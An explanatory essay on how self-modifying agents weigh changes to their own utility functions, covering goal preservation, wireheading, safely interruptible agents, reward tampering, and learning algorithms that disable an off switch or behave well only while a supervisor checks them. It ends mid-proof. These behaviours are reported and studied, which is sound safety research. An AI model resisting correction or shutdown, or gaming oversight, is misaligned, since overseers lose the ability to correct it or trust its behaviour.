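# How an agent's probability function links its actions to its future utility function

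## Agents whose actions can change what they want

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain, usually treats what an agent wants as fixed. The agent works out what each available action would probably lead to and takes the one whose results it rates highest. But some actions change what the agent wants. A person who tries an addictive drug may come to want little else, and a program with access to its own code can rewrite its goal. An agent that foresees such a change needs a way to account for it when comparing actions, and researchers have proposed several that lead to very different behaviour.

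*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a generally intelligent program that plays chess through a text interface. It submits strings such as "Knight F3" and gets back a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. The program's goal is a high reward, and its designer expects it to look for good chess moves. But the program discovers that, because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that sets its goal to the constant 1, so that every situation counts as perfect. Once the program has sent that command, it has nothing left to achieve, except perhaps to stop anyone from changing the goal back.

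Whether a rational program would send the command depends on how it calculates, and two calculations that both look reasonable give opposite answers.

### The plain formula

A *utility function*, written u, is a rule that gives each possible course of events a number, higher being better by that rule. A *probability function*, written P, records how likely the agent takes each course of events to be. The *expected utility* of an action a is the average of the utilities, weighted by the probabilities:

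EU(a) = Σ_w P(w | e, a) × u(w)

The notation follows Stuart Armstrong's 2012 post *Cake, or death!*. Each w is a possible world, e is the evidence the agent has already seen, and P(w | e, a) is the probability of being in world w given that evidence and given that the agent does a. The agent computes the sum for every action open to it and takes the action with the highest total. (Philosophers disagree about whether "given a" should treat the action as a piece of news or as an intervention, but nothing in the chess case turns on that.)

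Suppose the chess program assigns a utility of 1 to a win and 0 to anything else, and assigns a 60% probability to winning if it moves its knight. The expected utility of the knight move is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a talk to AI researchers, gives the standard reason from economics for describing an agent this way. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy without ever ending up better off by their own standards. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent avoids this kind of loss only if it behaves as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

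For an agent that acts many times, the evidence is a *history*, h, which is the sequence of actions and observations so far. Everitt and colleagues also treat a whole world as a history, but an infinite one. They score it by adding up the utility of each step, multiplied by a higher power of a discount factor between 0 and 1 for later steps, so that near-term utility counts for more. In their chess example, the utility of a step is the latest reward.

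A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every history. It covers histories in which the agent has learned a lot as well as those in which it knows nothing, so ordinary learning does not change the policy. A standard learning algorithm may play a position differently after a thousand games than after ten while following the same policy throughout.

An agent's *goal state* is the utility function it has at a given time. Its present goal state is u, and the goal state that results from an action is u′. For the chess program, u is "the latest reward", and the command leads to a u′ that equals 1 whatever happens.

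### An agent inside its own environment

In the textbook picture, the agent sends out actions and receives observations, and the world can't affect it in any other way. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, object that this puts agents "outside" the environment, when real agents are part of it. In the discussion under *Cake, or death!*, a commenter calls the picture Cartesian, after Descartes' separation of mind from matter, and gives AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, as the purest example. AIXI considers complete models of the outside world but can't represent the fact that part of that world produces its own computations, so it can't recognize why dropping a hammer on its own head would be a bad idea.

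A real machine's actions can easily change the machine itself. Everitt and colleagues mention a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code, and a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. Only the robot intends the change, but in both cases an action aimed at the outside world alters whatever will choose the next action.

The textbook assumption is easy to miss because it sits inside the formula. Here is the usual way to compute value over many steps, as Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, sets it out, with o for an observation:

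value(h) = weight × u(h) + max_a value(h, a)

value(h, a) = Σ_o P(o | h, a) × value(h, a, o)

The weight is the discount on that step. Using "max" assumes that whoever acts next will pick the best action as measured by u. This assumption is false after the chess program has sent its command, because the next move comes from a program that rates all moves equally.

The repair starts by treating the agent as part of the world, so that a full description of a world includes the agent's later goals. Its later utility function is then another uncertain fact that depends on its action. The agent can assign a probability P(u′ | h, a) to having utility function u′ after history h and action a. For the chess command, that probability is 1. For the rover and the rock, it might be spread over many possible outcomes, most of them hard to describe.

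Including the fact in the probability function doesn't yet settle what to do with it. In the earlier example with the 60% chance, suppose the program can attach the command to its knight move without giving anything up, and that it would have only a 5% chance of winning if it no longer cared about winning. These figures are made up for illustration.

- If the program forecasts its later moves as though its goal had not changed, the knight move with the command attached is worth 0.6. That equals the value of the move alone, so the program has no reason to send the command and none to hold back.
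- If it forecasts that the later moves will come from the new goal, but still scores the game by the old one, the command brings the value down to 0.05 and the program leaves it alone.
- If it scores the result by the new goal, the value is 1, because the new goal gives 1 to everything, and the program sends the command.

The chess and the starting goal are the same in all three calculations. Everitt and colleagues call the first forecast "ignorant" and the second "realistic"; plainer names are an *ignoring* and an *anticipating* forecast. The *present-value rule* scores by the old goal, and the *resulting-value rule* scores by the new one. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the power to self-modify is harmless to the original goal if and only if the agent anticipates the change and scores by its present utility function. They assume that the original goal was a good one.

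A similar but separate problem arises when an agent tampers with its evidence or reward without changing its utility function. Omohundro imagines a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its utility function is "make this register as big as possible", the robot can increment the register without playing chess. This satisfies the unchanged utility function in a way nobody intended. Everitt and colleagues reserve the word "wireheading" for this sort of tampering, and they point out that their result does not prevent it. A program that would never change its own goal might still hack the chessboard software to get a reward for every move.

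### Having a utility function and its being correct

After the command, the chess program will certainly have the constant 1 as its goal, but that doesn't mean it should have been pursuing the constant 1 all along. "After action a I will have u′" is a prediction about a machine, like "after I hit this rock my wheel will be bent". Judging whether u′ is the correct utility function requires a standard that someone has to supply, such as what the designers meant or what morality requires.

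*Cake, or death!* writes the second statement as P(C(u) | w), the probability that u is the correct utility function, given that the world is w. In Armstrong's example, an agent might be 99% certain that "murder is bad" is the correct morality, given a world where every programmer it asks tells it so. The C stands for correctness under whatever method of learning values the designers have chosen. He adds that some moral realists, who hold that there are moral facts to discover, would drop the C and write P(u | w). That notation is easy to misread, because P(u | w) could also stand for the probability that the agent *has* u.

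Either statement can hold without the other. The chess command makes the first true but leaves the second false. The reverse happens when designers discover they specified the goal badly. The corrected function is the right one, but an agent that judges by its present goal will resist having it installed.

Learning what to value and having one's goals changed are hardest to tell apart when an agent asks its programmers what it ought to value. Their answer is evidence about the correct utility function, and it also changes what the agent will pursue. An agent that considers only the change will treat the question as a threat to its present goals and may avoid asking. An agent that makes the opposite mistake treats every expected change of goals as a discovery about what it ought to value, including the change from the chess command.

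### How the problem arose

Most later work responds to an argument in Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in a conference volume in 2008). He argues that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. He uses the anticipating forecast and the present-value rule, though he doesn't name them. A change of goals alters everything the agent does afterward, so even a subtle change could make its whole future go badly by its current standards. In his example, a malicious arsonist gives a book-loving agent the goal of burning books. The agent would then fail at its original goal and work against it.

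He allows exceptions, in which an agent's current utility function favors changing that function. They all arise because the function is physically stored somewhere in the world. An agent could have the goal that its stored utility function should read zero, which would give it a reason to change the function. Storing the function might take so many resources that the agent does better by deleting parts it never expects to use. The third exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is the one later work has taken up. An agent might add to its goals a desire to retaliate even when this sets back its other goals, and show the result to a rival so that its threats become believable. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) build on this idea, suggesting that an AI might rewrite its goals to bargain, promise and resist blackmail more effectively.

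Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, from about the same time, is a design for an agent that may rewrite any part of its own code. As Everitt and colleagues describe it, the machine rewrites its code only after proving that the change would improve its future expected utility. Such a proof relies on a particular utility function, so this safeguard depends on which function the machine is required to use.

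In 2011, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring put the question in a mathematical setting in a pair of papers. In the first, the environment can read the agent's code. In the second, the environment can also change the code, and the agent has a "delusion box", a device for altering its own observations. They argue that under reasonable conditions a reward-seeking agent with such a box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact, though they present this as a "statement" with an "argument" rather than a theorem. The outcome is much the same as for the chess program, which had nothing left to do except protect its setup.

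In LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, a thought experiment connected with this work, the outcome depends heavily on the agent's probabilities. The agent is offered more reward than it could get in any other way, on condition that it makes itself unable to do anything afterwards except some default action. A utility maximiser accepts. If it was wrong about the offer, it ends up with very little and can no longer do anything about it.

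In the same year, Daniel Dewey proposed a different kind of agent, which starts out unsure of its utility function and has rules for updating its view. According to *Value learners & wireheading*, Dewey's agent weights each possible future twice, by how likely the action makes it and by the distribution over utility functions that would hold if that future came about. The agent's ordinary calculation now includes the link between its action and its later values, and the agent has no single present goal to defend. In a 2012 post, Armstrong asked what the second weight should mean for this kind of agent. Also in 2012, Hibbard proved that, under some usual assumptions, agents with a definite goal will not choose to modify it.

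### Where the positions part

A forecast that ignores how the agent's actions will change its utility function is hard to defend as reasoning, because it gets the future wrong. The textbook formula produces such a forecast by default, and the resulting agent may damage its own goals because it is indifferent to whether they change.

If the agent does forecast the change, someone has to decide whether to score the result by the agent's present values or its resulting ones. The present-value rule protects the agent's current goal, even if its designers badly want to undo it. The resulting-value rule doesn't protect that goal, and the agent has a reason to adopt whichever goal is easiest to satisfy.

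Under both rules, the agent does not treat its new utility function as evidence about which values are correct. Dewey's and Armstrong's agents can treat it as possible evidence, so the source of the change matters. Such an agent can learn something about correct values from a programmer's considered answer, but not from a bug in a text interface.

An agent that learns its values by acting may also be able to choose what it learns. It could ask one adviser and avoid another, or not ask when it can guess the answer and doesn't like it. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, works out when this becomes a problem and proposes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. The remaining dispute is over whether an agent should have any such power over its future values, and what would be lost by taking it away.

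## Writing the change of goals into the probability function

For each action, the agent's *goal-transition probabilities*, P(u′ | h, a), add up to 1 across all the utility functions it might have afterward, including its present one, u. An action that is certain to preserve u therefore has P(u | h, a) = 1. The link is *deterministic* when every probability is 0 or 1, as it is for the chess program's command. Otherwise the agent is uncertain which utility function it will have.

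### Certain and uncertain links

Everitt and colleagues make the link certain by putting it inside the action. In their Definition 5, an action is a pair (ǎ, v), where ǎ is a *world action*, such as a chess move, and v is the utility function the agent will have at the next step. Written as a goal-transition probability, this gives

P(u′ | h, (ǎ, v)) = 1 if u′ = v, and 0 otherwise.

An agent keeps its goal by picking a pair whose second part is u. The chess program can play its knight move as (Knight F3, u) or as (Knight F3, constant 1), and in both cases it can predict with certainty which utility function it will have afterwards.

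No real agent can adopt any function in the set at any time, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption overestimates the agent's powers. The assumption helps in proving safety, because an agent that declines to change its goal when it could do so at every step will also decline when it has fewer chances. But this reasoning doesn't cover accidents, because a rover that doesn't know what a rock will do to its computer isn't choosing whether to change its goal. Everitt and colleagues say the next step is to model an agent that has to learn how its actions affect it.

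The definition covers more than changes of goal in the everyday sense. For any policy, there is a utility function that gives 1 when the latest action is the one that policy would pick, and 0 otherwise. An agent maximising that function follows the policy. If the collision leaves the rover turning left at every rock, the model can represent this as a new utility function that rewards turning left at rocks, even though people wouldn't normally say the rover's goal had changed.

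The same paper has a parallel model in which the action specifies the next policy directly. A policy picks an action for every history, so if actions could contain any policy, the set of all policies would have to be bigger than itself. Everitt and colleagues avoid this contradiction by letting an action contain only the *name* of a policy, such as the text of a program, and accepting that some policies have no name.

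Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use a link that can be uncertain. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act so as to collect more of a numerical reward. A program called the implemented reward function, typically running on a nearby computer, calculates the reward, and it takes the place of the utility function here. The chance of each possible next reward function depends on four things:

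P(next function | present function, intended function, state, action)

The intended reward function is the one that would capture what the designers wanted. Including it lets the formula cover corrections by a user as well as changes the agent makes itself. A user who knows what the designers meant will probably move the reward function towards the intended one, while a random fault has no such tendency.

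*Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) describes an agent that learns these probabilities from its own history. For each past moment, the agent calculates how much utility followed and adds the result to its record of observations. It then looks for the most probable program that could have produced the whole record, giving shorter programs a higher prior probability, and uses this program to predict the value that would follow each possible next action. Because the record includes the agent's own calculations, the program has to describe the agent as well as the world. Hibbard again uses chess as an example. A chess program plays better when it searches more moves ahead, so an agent could learn this relationship and predict how well it would play with more computing power.

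Proofs are harder when the agent has to learn the link between its actions and its future utility function. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that a learned model would stop an agent from corrupting the human values it is supposed to serve, and he expects safety to depend on statistical confidence instead. Definition 5 supports clean theorems partly because it assumes the agent gets nothing wrong about itself.

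### From the action to the outcome

Knowing the later utility function doesn't yet tell the agent how good the action is. It has to forecast in three steps:

1. **From the action to the later function.** This is P(u′ | h, a).
2. **From the later function to the later actions.** The agent needs to know which policy it would follow if it had u′. Call this π_u′.
3. **From the later actions to the outcome.** This is P(w | h, a, π), the probability of world w if the agent takes action a now and policy π picks everything afterwards.

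Putting the steps together, and scoring the outcome by the present function u, gives the expected utility under an anticipating forecast:

EU(a) = Σ_u′ P(u′ | h, a) × Σ_w P(w | h, a, π_u′) × u(w)

An ignoring forecast uses π_u in place of π_u′. The sum over worlds is then the same for every u′, and since the goal-transition probabilities add up to 1, they drop out:

EU(a) = Σ_w P(w | h, a, π_u) × u(w)

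The agent can therefore have perfectly accurate beliefs about how an action will change its goal and still ignore them when it chooses, as Everitt and colleagues point out in their 2016 paper. Agents usually ignore self-modification because their models of the world leave it out, but an agent whose model includes it could maximise the same quantity.

The second step can be hard to work out because an agent with u′ will also make forecasts and may change its goal again, so π_u′ depends on what that agent expects of its successors. Everitt and colleagues handle this with a recursive definition, in which each agent in the sequence picks the best action according to its own utility function.

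### What modification independence assumes

In these formulas, a change of goals affects the outcome only through the agent's later actions. This is an assumption, which Everitt and colleagues call *modification independence*. Take a history h and delete every record of a change of goals, leaving only the world actions and observations. Call the result ȟ. The assumption is that

P(o | h, a) = P(o | ȟ, ǎ) and u(h) = u(ȟ)

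for every observation o and every utility function the agent could have. If two histories differ only in what the agent did to its goals, they have the same utility and the same prospects for the next observation.

This rules out a utility function that penalises self-modification as such. Everitt and colleagues would rather not need such a penalty. Some modifications are useful, such as a rewrite that speeds up the agent's calculations without changing its behaviour, and it may be hard to write a penalty that spares only those. The assumption also rules out environments that respond to the agent's code, as in one of the models that Orseau and Ring published in 2011.

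In the reward-tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues split the assumption into three conditions, each of which can fail in its own way:

- The reward function is *private*, meaning that it has no direct effect on the world. If other people can inspect it, the agent may have a reason to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The retaliating agent that Omohundro credits to Shulman exploits the same gap with threats.
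- The reward function is *uninformative* about how the world will behave. If the user's reaction to a change would reveal something useful, the agent may make the change to see the reaction.
- Rewards are *state-based*, so the score for a moment depends on the state of the world and not on which reward function is in force then. Omohundro's agent whose goal is for its stored utility function to read zero breaks this condition.

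They accept that many real settings won't fully meet these conditions. When all three hold, an anticipating agent that scores by its present function can have only one reason to influence its later function, which is to preserve it. An ignoring agent has no reason to influence it at all, and this result requires only privacy and state-based rewards. The agent doesn't plan on seeing its later reward functions, so it can't plan to learn anything from them.

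### A game of two moves

A two-move game illustrates the difference between the forecasts. It comes from a comment on Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions*, a 2012 post about replacing the reward in Hutter's AIXI model with a utility function. The agent can play A or B on each move. Between the moves, a program predictably rewrites the payoffs stored in the agent's memory.

| Moves | Score by u (before) | Score by u′ (after) |
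| --- | --- | --- |
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

An ignoring agent assumes that it will still have u at the second move. It expects to score 10 by playing A twice, whereas opening with B can give it at most 1, so it plays A. The program then rewrites the payoffs, and the agent plays B because u′ gives 10 for A followed by B. That sequence scores −1 under u, the worst result in the game.

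An anticipating agent works backwards from the second move, where its later self will play B whatever the first move was. Opening with A would therefore score −1 by u and opening with B would score 1, so the agent opens with B. It can't get the 10, because its later self won't make the second move that score requires.

The agent's goals are certain to change here whichever move it makes first, so P(u′ | h, A) and P(u′ | h, B) are both 1. The agent can't influence its later utility function but still needs to take it into account. Another commenter describes an agent that anticipates such changes as a set of agents, one for each possible utility function, playing a game against each other.

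Heinisch replies that the agent, which optimises for its current goals as though it will keep them, would not foresee its own later actions. Since AIXI is outside its environment, the only solution she can think of is that "maybe", after a lot of observation, a simplified model of the agent would emerge as one of the simplest explanations of what the agent sees.

An extension of the game, which is not in the thread, shows how much the agent would pay to prevent the change. Suppose that before the first move the agent can pay c to stop the program from running. If it pays, it keeps u, plays A twice and ends up with 10 − c. Otherwise, it can get at most 1. An anticipating agent will therefore pay up to 9. An ignoring agent expects to get 10 either way, so it won't pay even 0.01 and would accept 0.01 to let the program run.

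Now suppose that the change can't be stopped but happens only with probability p. Opening with A leads to −1 if the payoffs change and 10 if they don't, so its expected utility is

10 × (1 − p) − 1 × p = 10 − 11p.

Opening with B is worth 1 whether or not the utility function changes, since the agent follows it with B under either function. A is the better opening when 10 − 11p is greater than 1, or when p is below 9/11 (about 82%). Only the probability of a change after A affects the choice, so it makes no difference whether opening with B makes the change more or less likely.

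If the agent can also pay to prevent this uncertain change, it should pay at most 11p or 9, whichever is smaller. At a 10% risk, that is 1.1.

So an ignoring agent often does well enough. When nothing can stop the change, it picks the right opening as long as p is below 9/11, and even when the change is certain, it ends up only 2 points behind the anticipating agent. It does far worse when it could have stopped the change with little loss of utility, ending up with −1 instead of nearly 10.

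### The case for leaving the link out

Whether that last result is a defect depends on who wrote the program. If the designers found that u was a mistake and sent the program to correct it, they would much rather have the agent that won't give anything up to keep the program out. An agent has no reason to resist a change that its calculations leave out.

Orseau and Armstrong develop this idea in *Safely Interruptible Agents* for people who need to interrupt a robot while it is learning. Their robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it gets no reward. This lowers the average reward for going outside from 1 to 0.5, which gives the robot a reason to stay inside and sort boxes, even though the designers wanted it to go out and were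 only trying to keep it dry.

Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's policy, not as part of its task. The robot normally follows a policy π, but during an interruption it follows a different one, such as "stop moving" or "step back from the cliff". The chance of an interruption is θ × I(h), where I(h) depends on the situation and θ is a limit that rises towards 1 over time. Without this limit, constant interruptions could prevent the robot from exploring enough to learn its task. Roughly, an agent is *safely interruptible* if it learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again, however often people have done so before.

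They use a world with two states to show what happens to an agent that takes interruptions into account. An agent that always takes action a earns 1 per step, but it passes through a state where people can force it to take a worthless action. An agent that always takes action b earns 0.9 per step and never enters that state. With a discount factor of 0.5, always taking a is worth 2 if there are no interruptions, and always taking b is worth 1.8. If interruptions happen at least half the time, the value of always taking a falls below 1.75. An agent that plans for interruptions therefore chooses b, and people can never interrupt it. An agent that ignores them keeps taking a, so people can interrupt it whenever they need to.

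An interruption replaces the agent's policy and leaves its utility function alone, but this makes little difference in the three-step forecast. Whether the policy or the utility function changes, something other than the present goal determines the later actions. Likewise, in the 2016 self-modification paper, changing the utility function is just one way of changing the later policy for agents that score by their present function.

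Orseau and Armstrong describe an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate, though no computer could run the agent itself. They prove that, with two small changes to its design, the agent is safely interruptible, at least in the sense that its average shortfall from optimal behaviour approaches zero over time. They offer it as a counterexample to some people's worry that a very intelligent agent would resist being shut down because shutdown would reduce its expected reward.

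The reward-tampering paper applies the same approach to changes of goals, using a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function starts out rewarding rocks. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects the mistake. Other squares let the agent flip the settings itself. An anticipating agent that scores outcomes by its present reward function avoids both the user and the settings, and gathers rocks. The ignoring agent has no reason to avoid the user or to touch the settings, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

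However, the agent has no reason to seek out the user either. The correction works in this example because the agent would have to take a detour to avoid the user. If the user had been in a far corner of the grid, the agent would have had no reason to go there.

### What it costs to leave the link out

An agent that doesn't resist corrections won't resist damage either. Everitt and colleagues show this in Theorem 15, which states that an ignoring agent assigns the same value to two policies that are identical except for how they change the agent at one point. For example, one policy might leave the agent as it is while the other wrecks it.

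In the proof, the two histories differ after the change only in their records of what the agent did to itself. By modification independence, this difference affects neither the utilities nor the probabilities of later observations. Under the ignoring forecast, the original policy also picks every later action, and the theorem considers only policies that do not depend on past modifications. Every input to the calculation is therefore the same in both cases, so the totals are equal.

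An ignoring agent may therefore never modify itself, or may do so at any moment, depending on how it breaks ties. Everitt and colleagues point out that some of the policies it considers optimal perform arbitrarily badly by its original utility function, and they list self-damage as the main risk for this agent. They prove that the anticipating agent that scores by its present function makes only harmless changes to itself. The main risk they list for that agent is that it will resist modification by others.

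The result can be worse than a tie, because a small advantage is enough to make the agent choose the harmful action. If driving over the rock would save a few seconds, a rover that ignores damage to its computer will drive over the rock. In the same way, the ignoring agent in the two-move game gave up its goal for 0.01.

Such an agent can also undo its own work. In the grid, it may spend many steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then, after its reward function changes, spend more steps pushing them out to make room for diamonds. An agent that expected the change could have left the rocks where they were.

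For the same reason, it can't prepare for changes that people want it to prepare for. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that someone interrupts every night at 2am for an hour. The robot shouldn't fight the interruption, but it should avoid starting something at 1:59 that it can't safely abandon. They leave this case open and suggest it may need a completely different solution.

According to the reward-tampering paper, the choice between the two forecasts depends on whether it is more important that the agent protects its reward function from accidents or lets the user change it.

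### Which learning algorithms anticipate

Designers usually choose a learning algorithm rather than an explicit forecast, and the algorithm determines whether the trained agent takes account of changes to its later actions. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) works out how this differs between algorithms. In its model, the agent's policy proposes an action, but a different action may occur, for example because a supervisor overrides the proposal, a constraint blocks it, or damage to the agent scrambles it.

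They compare four algorithms. Three of them keep a running estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward will follow from taking action a in state s. After each step, the algorithm moves this estimate towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the next state. These three algorithms differ in how they calculate that value.

*Q-learning* uses the best action available in the next state, whether or not the agent will take it. *Virtual Sarsa* uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, as if nobody will interfere. Orseau and Armstrong had proposed this adjustment to Sarsa, an existing algorithm, to make it safely interruptible. *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action the agent actually takes next, even when interference changes it. *Evolution strategies* try out whole policies and favour those that collect more reward, without estimating the value of states.

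Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learn the policy that would be best if nobody ever modified the agent's actions, even though interference was present throughout training. This policy corresponds to the ignoring forecast. The proof requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, which a supervisor who always blocks some action would prevent.

Empirical Sarsa accounts for interference with its later actions, but not with the one it is about to take. It may learn to avoid a place where a supervisor will override it, but it won't adjust its present choice to avoid triggering an override. In some cases its policy never converges. Langlois and Everitt construct a world that replaces a particular action with a bad one when the policy is certain to pick it, so the action looks best only until then. The policy depends on forecasts that themselves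 depend on the policy, and in this world no policy is consistent with the forecasts it produces.

A method that maximises total reward directly, as evolution strategies try to do, accounts for everything that affects that reward. It can learn to avoid supervised places and to shape its policy so that the supervisor doesn't intervene.

To test these predictions, Langlois and Everitt trained all four algorithms on two small grid worlds adapted from earlier work by Jan Leike and colleagues. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent partway to its goal unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky lies on the agent's path. Drinking it gives a small reward, but after that, 90% of the agent's moves are replaced with random ones. Langlois and Everitt shrank the whisky grid and biased the random moves away from the goal to make learning easier.

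| Algorithm | What it looks at | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | Best action in the next state | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Action its own policy would pick | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Action that really happens | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Total reward of the whole policy | Yes | No |

No algorithm behaves well in both worlds, because the agents that leave the off switch alone drink the whisky, and the ones that avoid the whisky disable the switch. A learning algorithm does not distinguish supervision from drunkenness, since both replace the agent's later actions with others.

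The main text and the appendix give different figures for these two experiments (100 million training steps and 15 runs in one, 10 million steps and 10 runs in the other). The appendix reports that each algorithm's final behaviour was the same in every run. During training, though, individual virtual Sarsa runs switched back and forth in the off-switch world, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate.

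A third experiment used a reward function with a flaw that the agent could exploit, and a supervisor who checked the agent's behaviour in simulation before letting it act for real. Each algorithm learned a single policy across all 100 of its training runs. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, and the supervisor kept catching them. Empirical Sarsa learned to stay in the simulation, where there was no supervision. Evolution strategies took far more training but found a policy that behaved well during the check and exploited the flaw afterwards. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable here, although they earned the least reward, because their failures make the flaw obvious to the person in charge.

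Leike and colleagues had suspected that an algorithm's behavior depends on whether it learns "on-policy", meaning that it evaluates the policy it is currently following, or "off-policy", as Q-learning does. The results don't fit that explanation. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are also on-policy but behave differently from virtual Sarsa and from each other.

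It is less clear how methods behave when they adjust a policy directly instead of estimating values. Orseau and Armstrong didn't know whether such methods could easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested one of them, REINFORCE, in a choice between three options worth 1, 0 and −1. The environment favours whichever options the policy makes least likely, so the agent may not get the option it selects. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always selected the best option and averaged −0.46. Evolution strategies learned to select mostly the worst one and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its selections almost evenly between the top two options and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account of its behaviour to future work. The convergence proofs don't cover REINFORCE, and they assume a world small enough for the agent to keep a separate estimate for every state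 and action.

They do describe a way to get good behaviour in both grid worlds. The designer can treat the whisky's effect as part of the environment by recording the move the agent meant to make, so that Q-learning connects the agent's chosen moves with the stumbling that follows. The agent would then learn to avoid the whisky while still ignoring the off switch. This works only if the interference depends on what the policy would do in the current state, so it can't be used when a supervisor inspects the policy as a whole, as in the simulation experiment. The designer also has to decide in advance which changes the agent should foresee and which it should ignore. If nobody thought of a change, the algorithm's default will determine whether the agent foresees it.

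## Judging the change by present values

The present-value rule scores every outcome by the utility function the agent has when it chooses, including events that happen long after it has stopped using that function. People normally think about plans this way. An agent that combines this rule with an anticipating forecast will, with some exceptions, keep its current goals.

### Why a successor with other goals does worse

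Suppose the agent is considering replacing u with u′. Afterwards, it will pick whichever actions score best by u′. If those are also the best available actions by u, the change makes no difference; otherwise, the future will be worse by u than it could have been, possibly much worse. No u′ can lead the agent to actions that beat the best ones by u, so the change can't improve the future by the agent's present standard. In the chess example, sending the command cut the chance of winning from 60% to 5%.

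Omohundro's argument for goal preservation depends on this comparison, so it doesn't require the agent to be attached to its goals or to dislike change. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) lists goal preservation, greater efficiency, more resources and survival as four sub-goals that Omohundro expects of almost any efficient goal-directed system. The case for survival is similar, because a system makes no further progress towards its original goal if it is disabled or if it now works towards something else.

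*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, argues that an agent will never choose an action that would alter its utility function if it cares only about maximising that function and is intelligent enough to predict the change. "Never" is too strong, because the conclusion depends on further conditions, which formal versions of the argument identify.

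### Hibbard's proof

Hibbard considers an agent that can replace its own policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. After each history, the policy returns a pair consisting of an action and the policy that will choose next. The value of a policy is the utility of the present history plus the discounted value of the pair it returns. His agent, π\*, always picks the pair with the highest value.

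Proposition 4 is that π\* always picks itself as the next policy. Hibbard assumes that the discount factor is constant, that the environment cannot read or write the agent's program, and that the agent switches policy only for a strict improvement. He takes the last condition from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine and asks why an agent would bother to modify itself for no gain.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history, π\* picks an action a′ together with a different policy π′. Since π\* switches only for a strict improvement, a′ followed by π′ must be worth more than a′ followed by π\*. Both values are averages over the next observation, with the same probabilities, so π′ must be worth more than π\* after at least one observation. The history at that point and its utility are the same for both policies, so π′ must be worth more because it picks a better pair of action and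 policy next. This contradicts the definition of π\*, which picks the best pair after every history.

The agent can still learn. Hibbard points out that it improves its predictions by looking back at what has happened, since it can't judge a better model of the world by looking forward through its old one. The framework already includes this kind of improvement. The proposition covers changes the agent judges by looking forward, such as a change to its utility function or to how heavily it discounts the future. Hibbard also warns that a physical agent may make a mistake or fail to stop other agents from corrupting it.

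### Every optimal policy

Hibbard's result depends heavily on the condition that an agent changes its goals only for a strict improvement. An ignoring agent sees no difference in value between keeping its goals and wrecking them, so under this condition it keeps them too. Everitt and colleagues observe that the result therefore holds even for ignoring agents. It establishes that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, but other optimal policies may still modify it. Everitt and colleagues wanted to rule out bad outcomes, which takes more than showing that a good one is possible.

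Their value function makes the anticipating forecast explicit. Each action a combines a world action ǎ with the policy π′ that will choose next. For an agent whose present utility function is u,

V(π, h) = Q(h, π(h))

Q(h, a) = Σ_o P(o | ȟ, ǎ) × [u(ȟǎo) + γ × V(π′, hao)]

V(π, h) is the value of having π in charge after history h, which equals the value of the action π would take. Q(h, a) is the value of taking action a after history h. To calculate it, the agent considers each possible observation o and adds the utility of the resulting history to the value of having π′ in charge from then on, with the second value multiplied by the discount factor γ. To find that second value, the agent works out what π′ would do, including which policy it would install in turn. The policy can change at every step, but the utility function u stays the same throughout. Replacing π′ with π in the discounted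 term would give the ignoring forecast.

If an action instead installs a utility function u′, π′ is the best policy according to u′, so one theorem can cover both kinds of change.

Theorem 16 applies to an agent whose first policy, π₁, is optimal by this value function, and it assumes modification independence. At every later step t, whatever observations have arrived, and whatever policy π_t the agent has by then installed,

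Q(h, π_t(h)) = Q(h, π₁(h))

So the agent's choice is worth exactly as much, by its *original* utility function, as the choice its original policy would have made, even if the agent has rewritten itself many times.

Before the main proof, Everitt and colleagues show that self-modification doesn't raise the best value an agent can reach. For every self-modifying policy, there is an ordinary policy that takes the same world actions without modifying anything. Since utilities and observations don't depend on the modifications, the two policies have the same value. Adding the instruction "keep this policy" to the best ordinary policy therefore gives an optimal policy that never modifies itself. It also follows that the best value available after a history doesn't depend on earlier modifications.

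The theorem then follows by induction:

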